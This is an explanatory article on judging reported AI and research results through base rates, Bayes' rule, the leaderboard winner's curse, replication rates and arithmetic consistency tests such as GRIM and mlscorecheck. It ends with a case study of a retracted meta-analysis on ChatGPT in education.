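# Checking reported AI results against base rates

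## What a plausibility check is and which numbers it needs

A base-rate plausibility check compares a reported result with what researchers already know about results of the same kind. A base rate is how often something is true or happens in a group of comparable cases. In medicine, for example, a positive test for a rare disease is often wrong because so few people have the disease.

AI results need a plausibility check because developers often announce them without releasing the test items or the raw outputs. A laboratory may announce that its model has passed a difficult examination, or a vendor that its scanner almost never misses a weapon. These are self-reported scores, meaning that the system's developer measured and published them. Readers cannot repeat the measurement, so they have to judge the score from the number itself, the description around it and the record of earlier claims.

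Some checks use only arithmetic, with no base rate, to show that a number is impossible. For example, if the shares of a whole add up to 108%, something in the report is wrong. *An Introduction to Forensic Metascience* (Heathers, 2025) gathers many such consistency tests, which calculate whether reported numbers could all come from the data described. Motulsky's *Book Review* describes them as ranging from adding up percentages to GRIM, which tests whether a given number of whole-number answers can produce a reported average.

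Other checks can show only how improbable a number is, and they need more inputs. For example, a claim that software halves the time nurses spend on paperwork is arithmetically possible, so whether to believe it depends on what similar software has done before.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. A claim with a probability of 5% has odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, and the rule is then a single multiplication:

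odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose that 5% of comparable claims are true, and that a striking in-house score appears for 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Of 1,000 such claims, 50 are true, and 45 of those have a striking score. The other 950 are false, and 95 of those have one too. So only 45 of the 140 claims with striking scores, or about 32%, are true, even though a striking score is nine times as likely for a true claim as for a false one.

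Someone other than the developer can then re-test the system, ideally on unseen items. If 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones pass this re-test, a pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 18. The odds become 162 to 19, a probability of about 90%.

The starting figure matters a great deal, as the same two pieces of evidence show when the base rate changes:

| Share of comparable claims that are true | After a striking in-house score | After passing an independent re-test as well |
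|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 62% |
| 5% | 32% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% | 98% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |

Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the re-test can detect what the first test missed. Suppose that false claims earned their scores through leakage, and that the outside tester uses the same items. Leakage means that information about the test answers reached the model before or during the test. Most of those false claims will pass again. If 80% of them pass, compared with 90% of true claims, the re-test multiplies the odds by only 90/80, and the probability that the claim is true rises only from 32% to 35%.

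In the example, a reader who dismissed all 140 striking scores would correctly reject 95 of them but would also reject 45 true results. A true result that a plausibility check marks as suspect is a false alarm, and no check that flags results as improbable avoids false alarms altogether.

### Comparable with what, and how large is large?

A claim's reference class is the group of past results a reader compares it with. A claim rarely has one obvious reference class. A new coding score, for example, can be compared with all past coding scores, with the same laboratory's earlier scores, or with in-house scores that outsiders later re-tested. The base rate can differ a lot between classes, and a narrow class resembles the claim more closely but may contain only a few cases.

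Comparing the sizes of differences takes two more quantities, the standard deviation and the effect size. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely individual values spread. An effect size is how large a difference is, often expressed in standard deviations of the outcome. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 15 points and a course raises them by 3 points, the effect size is 0.2. Dividing by the standard deviation lets a reader compare gains measured on different scales.

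The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to chance alone. For a pass rate p on n tasks, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. A model that passes 79.2% of 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points; with 50 tasks it would be 5.7. So a one-point lead over a rival may be due to which tasks happened to be chosen, though two models tested on the same tasks share some of that chance variation.

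### Why the results that get noticed overstate the truth

Selection means reporting or publishing the better results and leaving out the rest. It distorts the record even when every measurement is honest. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) describes a hypothetical experiment with 33 people in each of two groups and a true effect of 0.20 standard deviations. The standard error is about 0.25, so the observed difference has to reach roughly 0.49, more than twice the true effect, to count as statistically significant at the usual 5% level. About one such experiment in eight reaches that threshold, a share called the study's power. The experiments that reach it report an effect of about 0.6 on average, three times the true one. If journals print only those, every printed estimate is too high.

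Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it gets worse as power falls. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation by Andrew Gelman and John Carlin with 6% power, in which significant estimates came out at 9.7 times the true effect and 24% of them had the wrong sign. A stricter significance threshold doesn't fix the problem, because it lowers power and may make the exaggeration worse, as *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) points out.

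The 33-person experiment is hypothetical, but its ratio of true effect to standard error, about 0.8, is typical of medical trials. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) analysed 23,747 randomised trials from the database of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. In each trial, the estimated effect divided by its standard error equals the true ratio plus random error of known size, so removing that error from the spread of the observed ratios gives the spread of the true ones. The median true ratio was 0.84 and the median power was 13%. A trial with median power that reaches significance overstates its effect by a factor of about 2.9. When power is unknown, a result that only just reaches significance typically overstates the effect by a factor of 1.7.

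A reader can also use those figures to shrink a new estimate towards zero by the amount that the reference class implies. On the distribution that van Zwet and colleagues fitted, a result right at the 5% threshold shrinks to a little under two thirds of its reported size. They expect many analysts to object that the trial they are analysing is not interchangeable with tens of thousands of others on unrelated treatments. Their modest answer, which seems right, is that the broad average is a yardstick. The chance of success should be at least the average if specific knowledge justifies optimism, and at most the average if it justifies pessimism.

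The winner's curse also affects AI leaderboards, the public tables that rank models by their score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. The top model owes its place partly to ability and partly to a lucky match with the tasks. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-engineering tasks that had 173 entries in February 2026. They drew thousands of random samples of 268 tasks, ranked the entries on each sample, and measured how far each sample's winner outscored its own result on the full benchmark. Rescaled to 500 tasks, the excess was 0.9 percentage points for the two leaders, which had tied at 79.2%. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

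Across 14 benchmarks, the top score was overstated by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest overstatement on a test of only 50 items. Xu and colleagues also tested the correction by picking winners on one half of each benchmark and scoring them on the held-out half. The correction reduced the average discrepancy from 2.38 points to 0.73. The bias falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. These figures cover only luck in the draw of tasks, and leakage and selective reporting can add to the overstatement. A ten-point jump on a 500-task benchmark is far too big to come from this kind of luck, so a reader has to look for another explanation.

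Researchers can also adjust or repeat analyses until a result is significant enough to publish, which economists and psychologists call p-hacking. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (Cai, Pernoud and Xu, 2026) separates a fast form, such as repeating a whole experiment and discarding the failures, from a slow form, such as trying different cut-offs for outliers. Training an AI model ten times and reporting the best run is much like the fast form. In the paper's model, the fast form always makes published results more exaggerated. The slow form does so where selection for significant results is weak, but reduces the exaggeration where selection is strong, because the adjusted results fall just above the significance threshold and lower the published average. The model's estimates for real literatures suggested that p-hacking had offset up to 54% of the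 bias in studies of behavioural nudges and had increased it by 27% in studies of development aid. A reader therefore cannot correct for exaggeration by the same amount in every field.

### How often published findings hold up

A replication rate is the share of published findings that hold up when others repeat the study. The best-known early figure comes from *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), for which researchers repeated 100 psychology studies from three leading journals, using the original materials where they could get them. Of the 97 studies that had reported a positive result, 35 (36%) produced a significant result in the same direction when repeated. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 should have replicated. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.403 to 0.197.

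In that project, findings that raters considered surprising replicated somewhat less often. The replication rate also depended heavily on the reference class, at 25% for social psychology and 50% for cognitive psychology. A published record can look much more reliable than it is. P-curve, a technique for judging a literature from its significant results alone, predicted a 91% success rate for the same project, according to Replication Index, a blog that favours a rival method.

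The largest recent count comes from SCORE, a programme with 865 researchers and funding from the US defence research agency DARPA. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. By the usual criterion, a significant result with the same pattern, 49.3% of papers and 55.1% of claims replicated. The median correlation dropped from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Replication rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, though education contributed only 13 papers. Tim Parker, a biologist who was not involved in the project, told The New York Times (2026) that the low rate was in line with earlier, smaller studies.

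The "about half" figure depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions to the same evidence and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate comes from pooling the new data with the original data, which builds the original success into the test. The lowest comes from requiring the original effect to fall within the margin of error of the new one. A failed replication doesn't prove a claim false, because the repeat can miss a real effect by chance or differ from the original in some way that matters. A successful repeat can also share the original's flaw. Some decline was inevitable because the project repeated only positive results, and lucky results tend to fall back towards the average on a second try.

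A replication rate describes findings that have already produced a positive result. In the worked example of Bayes' rule, it therefore corresponds to the 32%, not to the 5%, which was the share of true claims before anyone had seen a score. A reader who started from 49% and then multiplied the odds by nine for the positive result would count the same evidence twice. A replication rate from another field is also a poor substitute for figures from the field being checked, and machine learning has its own replication studies.

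Besides measuring replication, SCORE checked whether papers' data were available, and found that they were for only 24% of 600 papers, according to *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026). Researchers repeated the original analysis on the original data for 143 papers and got exactly the same result for 54%, and at least approximately the same for 74%. They got exactly the same result for 77% of the papers whose original team had shared both data and code, but for only 11% of those whose dataset had to be rebuilt from public sources. A repeated analysis can therefore differ from the published result even when no new data have been collected.

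The programme also tested whether judgement alone can sort good claims from bad, which is roughly what a plausibility check attempts. People in discussion groups forecast the replication outcome correctly 76% of the time, and people in prediction markets 78%, compared with about 50% for guessing. None of the three automated systems was consistently effective. Informed people seem able to do noticeably better than chance without seeing new data, but they will still be wrong about one claim in four or five.

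### What else could explain a result that looks too good

When a number lies far outside its reference class, at least six explanations compete:

- A typing or reporting error: someone misplaced a decimal point, swapped two columns or gave the wrong sample size.
- Leakage, so that the score reflects knowledge of the answers.
- Selection: the developer reports the best of many runs, or the best of many benchmarks.
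- A weak comparison, in which the new system beats an outdated rival or one that nobody tuned with equal care.
- Fabrication of some or all of the data.
- A real advance.

A flag from a plausibility check doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. Under the odds form of Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two explanations only when it is more likely under one than under the other. If leakage and fabrication would each produce a near-perfect score nine times in ten, seeing that score doesn't change the odds between them. Further evidence of a different kind, such as a test on fresh items, the raw data or the code, can distinguish them.

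Even an impossible number proves only that the report is wrong as printed, and the cause could as easily be a misprint as fraud. Motulsky credits Heathers with insisting that an inconsistency does not automatically prove misconduct. Medical reviewers apply the same principle in *INSPECT-SR*, a tool for deciding whether a clinical trial is trustworthy enough to include in a review. It covers trials made problematic by honest critical errors as well as by fraud, and according to Cochrane's *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence*, reviewers can use it without proof of deliberate wrongdoing.

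## Eye-scan software and scores that arithmetic rules out

The simplest consistency test, GRIM, uses the fact that the average of N whole numbers is always a whole number divided by N. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) explains it with an invented study in which 28 people rate, from 1 to 7, how likely it is that pigs can fly, and the reported average is 5.19. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but a total of 145 gives an average that rounds to 5.18, and 146 gives one that rounds to 5.21, so no set of 28 ratings can average 5.19.

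GRIM stands for Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means, where granularity is the gap between neighbouring possible values. With 28 ratings, an average can end in only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals, so a randomly mistyped average would fail the test about 72% of the time. With 75 ratings it would fail 25% of the time, and with 100 or more the test is useless because every two-decimal average is possible. The test is more likely to flag a paper that contains several errors. If a study of 75 people reports six wrong averages, there is an 82% chance that at least one fails.

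Brown and Heathers tried the test on 260 recent articles from three leading psychology journals. Only 71 reported averages that the test could check. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible average and 16 contained several. They then asked for the data behind the 21 articles with the more serious problems and obtained data, or enough detail to check, for nine. All nine had reporting errors, and eight had errors of the kind GRIM detects.

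Most of the causes were mundane. In one article, a spreadsheet formula covered the wrong cells, so the first group's average and standard deviation went into the second group's data. In others, the researchers had excluded participants without updating the reported number of participants. The consequences were sometimes serious, and Brown and Heathers saw a strong case for retracting one article. They also raised a false alarm about an article whose averages were correct, because they treated a rating as a single question when it was an average of several. The nine articles may understate the problem, because researchers with something to hide are presumably less willing to share their data.

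*The GRIMMER test* (Anaya, 2016) extends the method to standard deviations, which are also granular for whole-number data. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, equals the average of the squared values minus the square of the average. Suppose five whole numbers have a reported average of 1.0 and a variance of 0.2. Their sum must be 5, and the sum of their squares must be 5 × (0.2 + 1²), or 6. But squaring keeps odd numbers odd and even numbers even, so an odd sum requires an odd sum of squares. Since 6 is even, the reported pair is impossible. Anaya listed the variances possible for each sample size up to 99 and the averages that can occur with each variance. A reported pair passes if the average passes GRIM, the variance is on the list, and the list matches that variance with that average. Anaya could not prove that the lists were complete.

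### Which benchmark scores are possible?

A benchmark score is usually an average of ones (correct answers) and zeros (wrong answers), so the same test applies. GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of graduate-level science questions, has 198 items. Answering 158 correctly gives a score of 79.8% and answering 159 correctly gives 80.3%, so a single run cannot score anything in between.

There are 1,001 one-decimal scores from 0.0% to 100.0%. The number of items decides how many of them a single run can reach:

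| Items in the benchmark | Share of one-decimal scores that are possible | Chance that a random wrong score fails | The same chance with two decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 198 | 20% | 80% | 98% |
| 500 | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0% | 90% |

The test works well on small benchmarks, where scores are least precise, but it fails on large ones unless the developer reports more digits. If developers reported the number of correct answers, the calculation would be unnecessary.

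SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering benchmark, has 500 tasks, so each task is worth 0.2 percentage points and every score ends in an even digit when written to one decimal place. Its two leading entries tied at 79.2% in February 2026, which means each passed 396 tasks. If a comparison table lists 76.3% for a model, that score cannot be the result of one full run, because passing 381 tasks gives 76.2% and passing 382 gives 76.4%.

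The score could still be honest. If the developer ran the benchmark twice and the model passed 381 tasks once and 382 the other time, the average is 76.3%. The score is also 76.3% if 23 tasks would not run on the developer's machines and the model passed 364 of the other 477. A benchmark that gives partial credit could produce it too, although SWE-bench tasks normally either pass or fail. Someone may also have misread a chart or mistyped a digit. The first things to check are the number of runs and the number of tasks, which developers often put in a footnote. They matter even if nobody made a mistake, because a score on 477 tasks is not quite comparable with a rival's score on 500.

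Averaging over runs also weakens the test. Two runs over 500 tasks give 1,000 results, so every score with one decimal place is possible. Five runs over 198 questions give 990, which leaves only about 1% of such scores impossible. Repeated runs are good practice because they give a better estimate of what a model can do, but they also make the reported score harder to check in this way.

### How one score limits another

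Much medical AI sorts items into two groups, such as diseased and healthy, and papers usually report several scores for the same test. Sensitivity is the share of positive items (the diseased ones, say) that the software identifies correctly. Specificity is the share of negative items that it identifies correctly, and accuracy is the share of all items. All three come from just two unknown whole numbers, the correct positives and the correct negatives. Two of the scores therefore nearly fix the third:

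accuracy = share of positives × sensitivity + share of negatives × specificity

Suppose a paper describes a test set of 50 positive and 200 negative items and reports a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.93. Each score is possible on its own, but the three cannot all come from that test set. A sensitivity of 0.90 means 45 correct positives, and a specificity of 0.95 means between 189 and 191 correct negatives, depending on the rounding. That makes 234 to 236 correct out of 250, which gives an accuracy of 0.94 in every case, not 0.93.

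Rearranging the formula gives a clue to what happened:

share of positives = (specificity − accuracy) ÷ (specificity − sensitivity)

Here the share of positives is 0.02/0.05, or 40%, whereas the paper's description implies 20%. A test set of 50 positives and 75 negatives would fit all three scores. Perhaps the researchers left out most of the negative items and didn't mention it. So the check can rule out a description of an experiment and sometimes indicate which experiment took place.

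### What 100 papers on retinal vessels had counted

György Kovács and Attila Fazekas used this reasoning in *A new baseline for retinal vessel segmentation* (2021) to examine papers on software that traces blood vessels in photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The software labels each pixel as vessel or background, so every pixel is a test item. Most researchers rank their methods on DRIVE, a public set of 20 training and 20 test images in which people have marked the vessels by hand. Because they use the same 20 test images, their published scores should be comparable.

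They often were not, because of the shape of the images. The camera records a round area, called the field of view, in the middle of a rectangular frame. The pixels outside it make up about 30% of the frame and are easy to recognise as background. Some researchers scored only the field of view, while others scored the whole frame, and most papers didn't state which. Counting the outer pixels leaves sensitivity unchanged but raises specificity and accuracy. If a program is 94% accurate inside the circle and labels everything outside correctly, its accuracy over the whole frame is 0.7 × 94% + 30%, or 95.8%.

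Human scores also depend on which pixels are counted. DRIVE includes tracings by a second person, which researchers use as a human standard. That person's accuracy is 0.9473 within the field of view and 0.9636 over the whole frame. If a paper compared a program's whole-frame accuracy of 0.955 with the human's 0.9473, the program would seem to beat the human, although it does worse on the same pixels.

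Kovács and Fazekas could work out which region a paper had used because the two regions contain different numbers of negative pixels. They tested the published scores of 100 papers against both regions. In about 30% of the papers the scores fitted neither, and for the rest Kovács and Fazekas could identify the region. Almost all the papers ranked methods using figures that were not comparable with one another.

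Scoring the whole frame consistently raised the reported numbers, so the rankings favoured methods scored that way over others that may have been just as good or better. Once the region is known, you can undo most of the inflation by subtracting the outer pixels from both the correct answers and the total. In the example above, (95.8% − 30%)/0.7 gives 94%. Kovács and Fazekas corrected the whole-frame scores in a similar way and re-ranked the methods.

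The error arose when researchers ranked whole-frame scores beside field-of-view scores. The arithmetic in a whole-frame paper could be entirely correct, and a reader who checked that paper on its own would have found nothing wrong. A base-rate check can go wrong in the same way, because a new whole-frame score looks like a jump in performance when the reference class consists of field-of-view scores.

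### Testing scores averaged over several splits

Kovács and Fazekas (2023) turned the method into a free software package, *mlscorecheck*. A user enters the reported scores, the number of decimal places and a description of the experiment, and the package calculates whether any set of counts could have produced all the scores. For a single test set, it goes through every possible number of correct positives, works out which numbers of correct negatives each score would allow, and checks whether any whole number fits all the scores. The package handles 20 scores of this kind. It also includes descriptions of ten public medical datasets, seven of them for retinal images.

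Small datasets often need a more complicated test because researchers usually evaluate software on them by cross-validation. They divide the data into, for example, five folds, train the software on four, evaluate it on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been held out once. If they pool the counts from all five folds, the ordinary test still works. More often they average the five folds' scores, and the counts behind those scores can differ from fold to fold. Even with only ten positives and ten negatives in each fold, there are about 10 billion combinations to try.

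*Testing the consistency of performance scores reported for binary classification problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2024) uses integer linear programming, a standard method for deciding whether any whole numbers satisfy a list of linear conditions, instead of trying every possibility. This approach works only for accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity). If a paper doesn't report how the positives were spread over the folds, the package can test every possible spread.

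Their example is predicting premature birth from electrical signals of the uterus. The public dataset has 38 recordings from pregnancies that ended early and 262 from others, and several papers had reported almost perfect predictions on it. A team that included Kovács had already rebuilt the methods of 11 such papers and could not reproduce the results. The most likely cause was leakage. The original researchers had balanced the two groups by generating artificial positive recordings that closely resembled the real ones, which is a legitimate way to improve training data. But they had apparently done so before dividing the data into folds, so the software was tested on near-copies of recordings used to train it.

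Rebuilding 11 methods is a lot of work, but Fazekas and Kovács showed that the printed scores alone could have exposed the problem in at least one of the papers. It reported an accuracy of 0.9447, a sensitivity of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733 from five-fold cross-validation. There are 918 ways to spread 38 positives and 262 negatives over five folds, and none of them can produce those three scores. According to the paper, artificial recordings had brought the positives up to 244. With 244 positives, the package soon found a spread that fits the scores.

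Worked by hand, the formula for the share of positives gives nearly the same answer, (0.9733 − 0.9447)/(0.9733 − 0.9139), or about 48%. Positives make up 13% of the real dataset, but 48% (244 out of 506) once the artificial recordings are included. Averaging over folds makes the formula only approximate, but the gap between 13% and 48% is far too large for that to matter much.

Fazekas and Kovács simulated 1,000 experiments in which the artificial recordings had entered the test folds. The test detected this flaw in 71% of the experiments when the scores had four decimals, and in fewer when the scores had fewer decimals. On two public collections of skin-lesion photographs, it detected a different kind of error, a change of one unit in the last digit of the accuracy, practically every time if the scores had at least three decimals. The paper's general claim of at least 71% power with four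 decimals therefore applies to the flaws and datasets that Fazekas and Kovács simulated, and the figure could be lower for another dataset.

Fazekas and Kovács also applied the test to ten highly cited papers on classifying skin lesions, of which seven gave enough detail. Two of the seven had no inconsistencies. Three others each reported 18 to 32 sets of scores, of which 1 to 3 failed, probably because of typing errors. In the sixth paper, all 20 sets failed. Fazekas and Kovács tried several explanations, including that the paper had swapped accuracy and specificity, but none accounted for the scores. The seventh paper used an unusual weighting that made its "sensitivity" the same as accuracy, and its scores were possible once they allowed for that.

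The seventh paper matters for how much to trust the test. A failure shows only that the scores don't fit the assumed experiment, and the person running the test may have assumed the wrong one, as Brown and Heathers once did with GRIM. Fazekas and Kovács stress that the test cannot raise false alarms because it relies on exact calculation and involves no chance, but that is true only of the calculation.

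### How common are impossible scores?

Errors might be unusually common in retinal imaging, so a count from elsewhere in machine learning is useful. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (Shepperd, Guo and colleagues, 2019) checked 49 papers on software that predicts which parts of a computer program contain faults. Of the 2,456 results in those papers, 715 came with too little information to check, 1,479 passed, and 262 were inconsistent, which is about 15% of the results that could be checked.

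The inconsistent results came from 16 papers. Seven papers had a statistical error because they reported many significance tests without using a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests. One paper had both problems, so 22 of the 49 contained a demonstrable error. Shepperd and colleagues think the true figure is probably higher, since they looked for only two kinds of error and many results could not be checked. However, Fazekas and Kovács point out that DConfusion, the tool that reconstructed the counts, does not account for averaging over folds or accumulated rounding errors, so it may flag some correct results. The 49 papers were also a convenience sample from one narrow field.

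Even so, 45% is close to the 51% that Brown and Heathers found among testable psychology articles. Shepperd and colleagues also cite an analysis of 250,000 p-values in psychology, in which half of the papers had at least one p-value that did not match the statistics printed beside it. In 12% of the papers, the error might have changed the conclusion. Demonstrable errors seem to be about as common in machine learning as in psychology, although the three studies looked for different things.

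### Consistent but false, inconsistent but honest

Passing a consistency test is weak evidence that a result is true. Leakage usually leaves the arithmetic intact, because a model that has memorised the answers still gets a whole number of them right. Choosing the best of twenty runs leaves it intact too. Someone inventing a result can get a possible score by picking a number of correct answers and dividing by the total. The test for premature-birth papers worked only because the artificial recordings changed the number of test items. If the researchers had leaked information without adding items, their scores would have passed.

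Because honest errors are common, failing a consistency test is very weak evidence of fraud. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 papers contain fabricated data and all 20 fail the test, but so do 490 of the 980 honest papers. A failure then raises the probability that a paper contains fabricated data from 2% to only about 4%.

Fazekas and Kovács's own paper contains an example of an honest failure. To illustrate their method, they describe a test set of 7,000 items with an accuracy of 0.6801 and two other scores, and give two pairs of counts that are supposed to fit. The first pair is 743 correct positives and 4,031 correct negatives, which add up to 4,774 and give an accuracy of 0.6820. The scores as printed are impossible. If the accuracy is changed to 0.6821 and the rounding is as generous as they assume, their two pairs are the only ones that fit, so the error is probably a single wrong digit.

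Recalculating the t statistic can sometimes distinguish a typing error from something worse. Brown and Heathers imagine two groups of 44 people with averages of 5.36 and 4.77. The t statistic, which is the difference between the averages divided by its standard error, is 2.31. If the researcher types 5.63 instead of 5.36, the average fails the GRIM test, and recalculating t from the printed averages gives 3.36, while the printed t is still 2.31. That mismatch points to a typing error, because the software computed t from the correct data. If the printed t exactly matches the impossible average, a typing error is a poor explanation, and the reader has good reason to ask for the data.

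## ChatGPT in the classroom and effects larger than known ones

A result can pass every arithmetic test and still be much larger than any comparable result. In May 2025 Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a meta-analysis of ChatGPT in education in a Springer Nature journal. They averaged the results of 51 studies published between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and February 2025. They reported that students who used ChatGPT outperformed those who didn't by 0.867 standard deviations, which they called a large effect. They also reported moderate gains in how students perceived their learning (0.456) and in higher-order thinking (0.457).

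Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* reported that the paper had nearly half a million readers and more than 500 citations, 262 of them in Springer Nature journals. Education technology companies used it to promote AI products for the classroom, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026). Wang and Fan suggested that governments could encourage universities and secondary schools to use ChatGPT.

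Springer Nature retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, almost a year after publishing it. According to the retraction notice, the editor had lost confidence in the meta-analysis and its conclusions because of discrepancies in it, and the authors had not responded to the journal's enquiries. Government Technology pointed out that the notice listed no specific errors. Other researchers had described many by then, but a reader in May 2025 had only the paper and earlier education research.

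### What the record could have shown on the day of publication

The word "large" matches a convention proposed by the psychologist Jacob Cohen in the 1960s, which calls an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Kraft (2020) considers this a poor standard for education because Cohen based it on a few small laboratory experiments, mostly with undergraduates, and recommended it only where no better basis existed.

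Kraft drew a better benchmark from almost 750 randomised trials of education programmes that measured standardised test scores. The median effect was 0.1, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank, and about nine in ten effects were below 0.5. Kraft divided the effects into thirds and proposed calling anything below 0.05 small and anything above 0.20 large. In *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* (2023), Kraft added that 36% of the effects were below 0.05, and that publication bias, the tendency of journals and authors to favour positive results, surely hides many more failures.

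The table compares Wang and Fan's figure with others that Kraft and later critics cite. The last column shows where a student who started at the median would end up if test scores follow a bell curve.

| Result | Effect (standard deviations) | Middle student rises to percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 141 trials funded by a US and a UK education body | 0.06 | 52 |
| Free school breakfasts, mathematics | 0.09 | 54 |
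| Median of Kraft's trials | 0.10 | 54 |
| Intensive individual tutoring during the school day, mathematics | 0.23 | 59 |
| Average of over 300 older meta-analyses | 0.50 | 69 |
| Wang and Fan, ChatGPT | 0.87 | 81 |
| One-to-one or small-group tutoring in experiments published in 1984 | 2.00 | 98 |

Wang and Fan's effect is more than eight times the median and nearly four times the effect of intensive tutoring. *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) points out that an effect this large would also make ChatGPT more effective than intelligent tutoring systems, whose only purpose is to support learning.

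Kraft's trials may not be the right reference class, because they used broad standardised tests, whereas researchers studying a new tool often write their own test on the topic they have just taught. Kraft notes that effects on such tests are often two to four times as large. Allowing for that, a typical effect would be between 0.2 and 0.4, still less than half of 0.867.

A reader could also have compared the ChatGPT figure with the older meta-analyses, which averaged 0.50, and found it high but not astonishing. But Kraft attributes the large effects in that older research to small samples, weak designs and outcomes closely tied to the lessons. In the best-known example, from 1984, students of the psychologist Benjamin Bloom found a tutoring effect of 2.0 after three or four weeks of lessons in probability or map-making. Several recent studies of tutoring over a full school year found effects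 on standardised mathematics tests 8 to 20 times smaller than Bloom's.

Simpson (2023), in *Benchmarking a Misnomer*, objects that Kraft's benchmarks don't properly account for whether an effect is positive or negative. Many trials compare two ways of teaching, and the sign then depends on which one the researchers label as the treatment. An effect of −0.3 counts as "below 0.05" on Kraft's scale, although the difference is bigger than most. This objection to the lower cut-off seems fair, but it gives little reason to consider an effect of 0.867 ordinary.

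Chance was a poor explanation for such a large figure, because an average over 51 studies has a small standard error. Even if the studies' true effects varied with a standard deviation of 0.9, which is enormous for education, the standard error would be only about 0.13. A reader in May 2025 could therefore have concluded that the true benefit for learning was probably well below 0.867, and that something other than luck had raised the figure. The comparison with known effects could not identify the cause. It also could not prove the claim false, because some education programmes do have effects above 0.5.

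### Where the extra came from

Errors were part of the explanation. In *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic of the Arctic University of Norway listed mistakes in copying data from the original studies, inconsistent reporting and faulty analysis. They asked for editorial action, including retraction, after two weeks of correspondence with Wang and Fan had resolved nothing. According to Plagiarism Today, they also found that Wang and Fan's forest plot, the chart that shows each study's effect and the combined one, pointed to an effect nearer 0.5 than 0.867. Readers could have found that discrepancy without a base rate, because both numbers were in the paper.

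The corrected average is still 0.5, which is larger than the effects in about nine tenths of Kraft's trials. Explaining the rest required reading the studies. Lawson and colleagues did this for two meta-analyses, Wang and Fan's and an earlier one by Deng and others that had reported an effect of 0.70. Among Wang and Fan's 51 articles, they found a duplicate, a retracted study, an article with no control group, and another meta-analysis. In two more, the students had never used ChatGPT themselves. The rest contained 46 comparisons between students who used ChatGPT and students who didn't.

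Lawson and colleagues checked whether the two groups differed only in their use of ChatGPT. If one group solves problems with ChatGPT's help while the other gets no help, any gain could come from having help of some kind. The groups therefore needed comparable teaching methods, equal practice for the final test and equal time. Only 3 of the 46 comparisons demonstrably met all three conditions. In 17, the teaching methods clearly differed, and in 16 of those the difference favoured the ChatGPT group.

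That poor result is partly due to badly controlled studies, but much of it is due to missing information. If every unclear case gets the benefit of the doubt, 29 of the 46 comparisons pass instead of 3.

The outcome measures also had problems. Ten comparisons had no direct measure of learning and relied on things like students' own ratings or their motivation. In eight others, the ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT during the final test. In one translation study from Deng's set, for example, the ChatGPT group used the software to translate the test passage, while the control group had to translate it without any technology. A difference between these groups is real, but it measures the software's translation rather than what the students learned. As with leakage, the score reflects access to answers.

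This left 28 comparisons that measured learning directly. ChatGPT users did significantly better in 18 of them, but only two of those 18 demonstrably met all three conditions. Lawson and colleagues conclude that these studies cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from everything else that differed between the groups, not that ChatGPT is useless for learning.

### An audit of 14 meta-analyses

Wang and Fan's paper was one of many. In *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, Barshay (2026) counted 39 meta-analyses of AI in education, all of which reported substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at a community college in Indiana, audited 14 of them. Those 14 had more than 3,000 citations and were gaining about 200 a month.

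O'Neill described a mixture of "impossible statistics", "hallucinated references" and "overstated conclusions". Some of the underlying studies cited papers on generative AI supposedly published before the technology was available to the public, and some links led to unrelated studies. In one experiment, nursing students who studied for three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no study sessions. In another, the benefit was that students who chatted with an AI bot reported feeling less anxious. O'Neill said that just reading the abstracts would have exposed some of the errors.

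None of the 14 had adequately assessed publication bias or coherently defined what it was averaging, according to passages from the audit in Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*. The lack of a coherent definition is harder to fix than a wrong number. Beth Tipton, an expert on meta-analysis at Northwestern University, told Barshay that averaging all uses of AI in education is like asking whether mathematics education works, which depends on what is taught and how.

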